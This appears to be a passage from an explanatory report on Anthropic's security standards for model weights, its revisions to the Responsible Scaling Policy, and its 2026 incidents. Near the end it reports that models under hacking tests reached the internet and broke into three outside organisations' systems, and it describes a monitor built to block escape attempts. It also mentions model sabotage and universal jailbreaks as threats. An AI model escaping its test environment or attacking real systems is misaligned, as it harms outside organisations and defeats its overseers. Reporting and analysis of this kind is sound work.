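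Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) was more cautious about the same evidence, finding nothing to show that Anthropic regards every activist as a threat or that it investigated anyone at the protest Ellison described. Anthropic bars customers from using Claude for predictive policing or for tracking people's locations without their consent, but there was no evidence that its security staff had used Claude to monitor the protest. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

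## Has the team met the standards Anthropic set for it?

Anthropic put its main standard for protecting model weights, the ASL-3 Security Standard, into effect in May 2025, and judged for itself that its defences were good enough. Critics questioned that judgment, partly because the company had narrowed the standard about a week earlier. In 2026 Anthropic had several leaks and other security incidents, though there is no sign that any exposed the weights.

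### Security as a condition for stronger models

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, with stricter protection for more dangerous models. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) distinguished the risks of letting people use a model from the risks of merely possessing one, since a thief might steal it and use it to make weapons. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a stronger model but not yet protect it, so slow progress by Clinton's small team could postpone a new model.

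Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2, which required it to protect them against opportunistic attackers. It expected the harder ASL-3 requirements to matter within a year or two, and they took effect after 20 months.

| Version | Date | Main security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Before training an ASL-3 model, make theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states |
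| 2.0 | October 2024 | Meet an overall standard of protection, with a clearer account of which attackers it covers |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same standard, with more insiders left out |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and publish goals for improving them |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, but give full reports on the models' risks to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

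The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that version 2.0 replaced detailed lists of safeguards with results the company had to achieve. This let the security team change its methods as attacks changed, but also made compliance harder to check from outside. Anthropic did publish a non-binding list of planned controls on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), including fake model weights as bait for intruders and searches of the offices for listening devices.

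Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 security for any model that could either significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that dramatically sped up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

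### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 covers:

- politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies;
- state-backed attackers who use broad methods against many targets;
- Anthropic's employees, except those with access to the systems that process the weights.

It leaves out:

- states that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an employee;
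- around ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, which can build new attacks from flaws that nobody else knows about;
- employees who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time.

The standard therefore leaves out the attackers that worried Ladish and DasSarma most in 2022. Anthropic reasons that a model at this level should not add much to the harm such attackers can already do. A government with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that helps beginners. This reasoning is weaker if the government passes the stolen weights on to someone else. Version 1.0 was stricter on this point, requiring that even states be unable to steal the weights without significant expense.

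### What Anthropic put in place in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule out that it did. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

The two-party control that Anthropic had recommended in 2023 was now automated, and an employee who needed the weights also had to use a physical security key. Staff devices ran only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code needed a digital signature and sometimes an extra review, and Claude helped check the routine ones. The decoys for intruders were also in place.

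Anthropic called its limits on data leaving the cluster preliminary and somewhat experimental, and planned to tighten them over time. It also said it still had to reduce the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so a control on the list did not necessarily apply everywhere.

Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security. The actual share was 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. That was down from around 8% a year earlier, although Anthropic had expected it to rise. The number of security staff may well have gone up, because the company was growing quickly.

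Outside auditors had reviewed the early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hired specialists to attack its systems, and held several recognised security certifications. These are useful checks, but a design audit cannot show that the finished system works, and Anthropic gave few details of what the specialists found.

### The dispute over insiders

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had narrowed the standard for some insiders only days before it applied. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version also excluded employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights, even if they were acting alone.

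Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, its main fear was that many people would get hold of a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out did not change the risk much. For a model that automates research, the main danger was that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work, which it could do without being stolen.

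The reply has a gap, because a single employee who put the weights online could give many people a model without safeguards. It also does not explain the timing of the policy change. Even so, the change did not remove any defences. Two-party control makes theft harder for an employee with access, whether or not the standard covers that employee.

Greenblatt's objection is stronger as a criticism of how weakly the policy binds Anthropic than as a claim that Anthropic violated it. Anthropic was free to revise the policy and published the revision, so it did not violate the policy's terms. But a standard is unlikely ever to force a pause if the company can relax it just before it applies.

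### The dispute over cloud providers

A later post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that employees of cloud providers could access the weights, contrary to the policy's text. Anthropic runs its models partly on computers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, and some of those companies' employees control the machines. The standard covers corporate spies, and its exclusions don't mention spies at companies that host the weights.

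An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they could tell, the company was highly protected against everyone the standard covers. The employee included in this group staff at partner organisations who can physically reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. They also said they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against their own insiders and approval for access to its models. This requirement is better evidence than one employee's impression, but the report does not show that every partner meets it. The dispute depends on how hard it would be for an engineer at a cloud company to copy the weights, which outsiders cannot determine. Anthropic has broken its promise if copying them is fairly easy, even if nobody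 ever tries.

Confidential computing, which Clinton has long recommended, would help, because it shuts out a machine's administrators. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company considered a study of using it at every stage of a model's development, but chose two other projects.

A lapse in a different part of ASL-3 is a reason to want outside checks. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million conversations with contractors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The filters guard against misuse, not theft of the weights, but Anthropic had announced them as part of ASL-3.

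### From a promise to a set of goals

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its RSP, a complete rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company would not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

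Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The biggest change for the security team concerns models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for such models. Anthropic now recommends that developers have protection roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand capable state attackers. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger defences and monitor its internal work closely. It promises to delay development in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

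The writer thezvi said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was binding. Both can be right, because the old text allowed the change but people still had reason to expect that Anthropic would not make it.

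Anthropic now sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) had two main goals for security:

- By 1 January 2027, move towards keeping central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.
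- By 1 July 2027, complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements across its systems. In October it added the physical security of data centres, as it was building more of its own.

Neither deadline has passed. But Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, several months before the July deadline. The improvements may therefore come too late for the models that most need them.

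The company has finished two more experimental projects. In one, it built prototypes of isolated computing environments to find out how much they would slow down its work. It had postponed the first stage from May to September to put more people on the general improvements, and it did little of the planned work on physical security. In the other, it built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder had secretly altered a model, though it would not stop anyone from stealing one. Anthropic considers both projects broadly successful.

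### What the incidents of 2026 exposed

In spring 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked, as did material about a model the company had not yet released. The code may help competitors understand the tool, but running Claude still requires the model weights or access to Anthropic's service. The leaks are a reason to doubt how carefully Anthropic handled some of its confidential material, but they are weak evidence about the security of the weights, which have much stricter controls.

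In an incident in April, a group of people reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview regularly without permission. They got in with the login of someone who worked for a contractor that tests Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that its own systems were affected. The company can cut off someone who gets in this way, but not someone who has stolen a copy of the model's weights.

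On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents that had harmed other organisations. Three of its models got onto the internet during tests of their hacking abilities and entered the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. The partner was Irregular, which had also helped Anthropic design its system for confidential computing. In August Anthropic found a fourth case from January.

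According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The models could not have reached the weights from there, so the incidents do not test how well Anthropic protects them. They are better evidence of how well it monitors its models. The company began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest case then known had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had not been watching one of its riskiest activities closely enough, though the alarms on the weights are different and may be better.

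### What Anthropic changed

On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused the riskiest tests and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test unreleased models with weaker safeguards now have to follow stricter rules. They should cut test environments off from the internet by default, check this before every test, tell the model exactly what it may attack and watch it as it works.

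Anthropic said its internal security played no part in the July incidents because they happened in a partner's environment. That is fair for the security of its model weights. But Anthropic chose the partner and could have checked the connection itself, as it had acknowledged in July.

The security team had begun a larger effort in early April, before these incidents came to light. It had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was an attractive target and employees were using many more AI agents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to security and safeguards. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

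This is good evidence that security could take priority over other work, even though the RSP no longer required a pause. Anthropic set its computer clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, a clear improvement on the preliminary limits of 2025. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. In 2023 it had recommended that nobody have standing access to the most important systems, so almost three years later it had not fully followed its own advice.

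In September Anthropic announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would investigate the four testing incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation covers the models' behaviour in those tests, so it is unlikely to settle whether an insider or a cloud provider's engineer could copy the weights.
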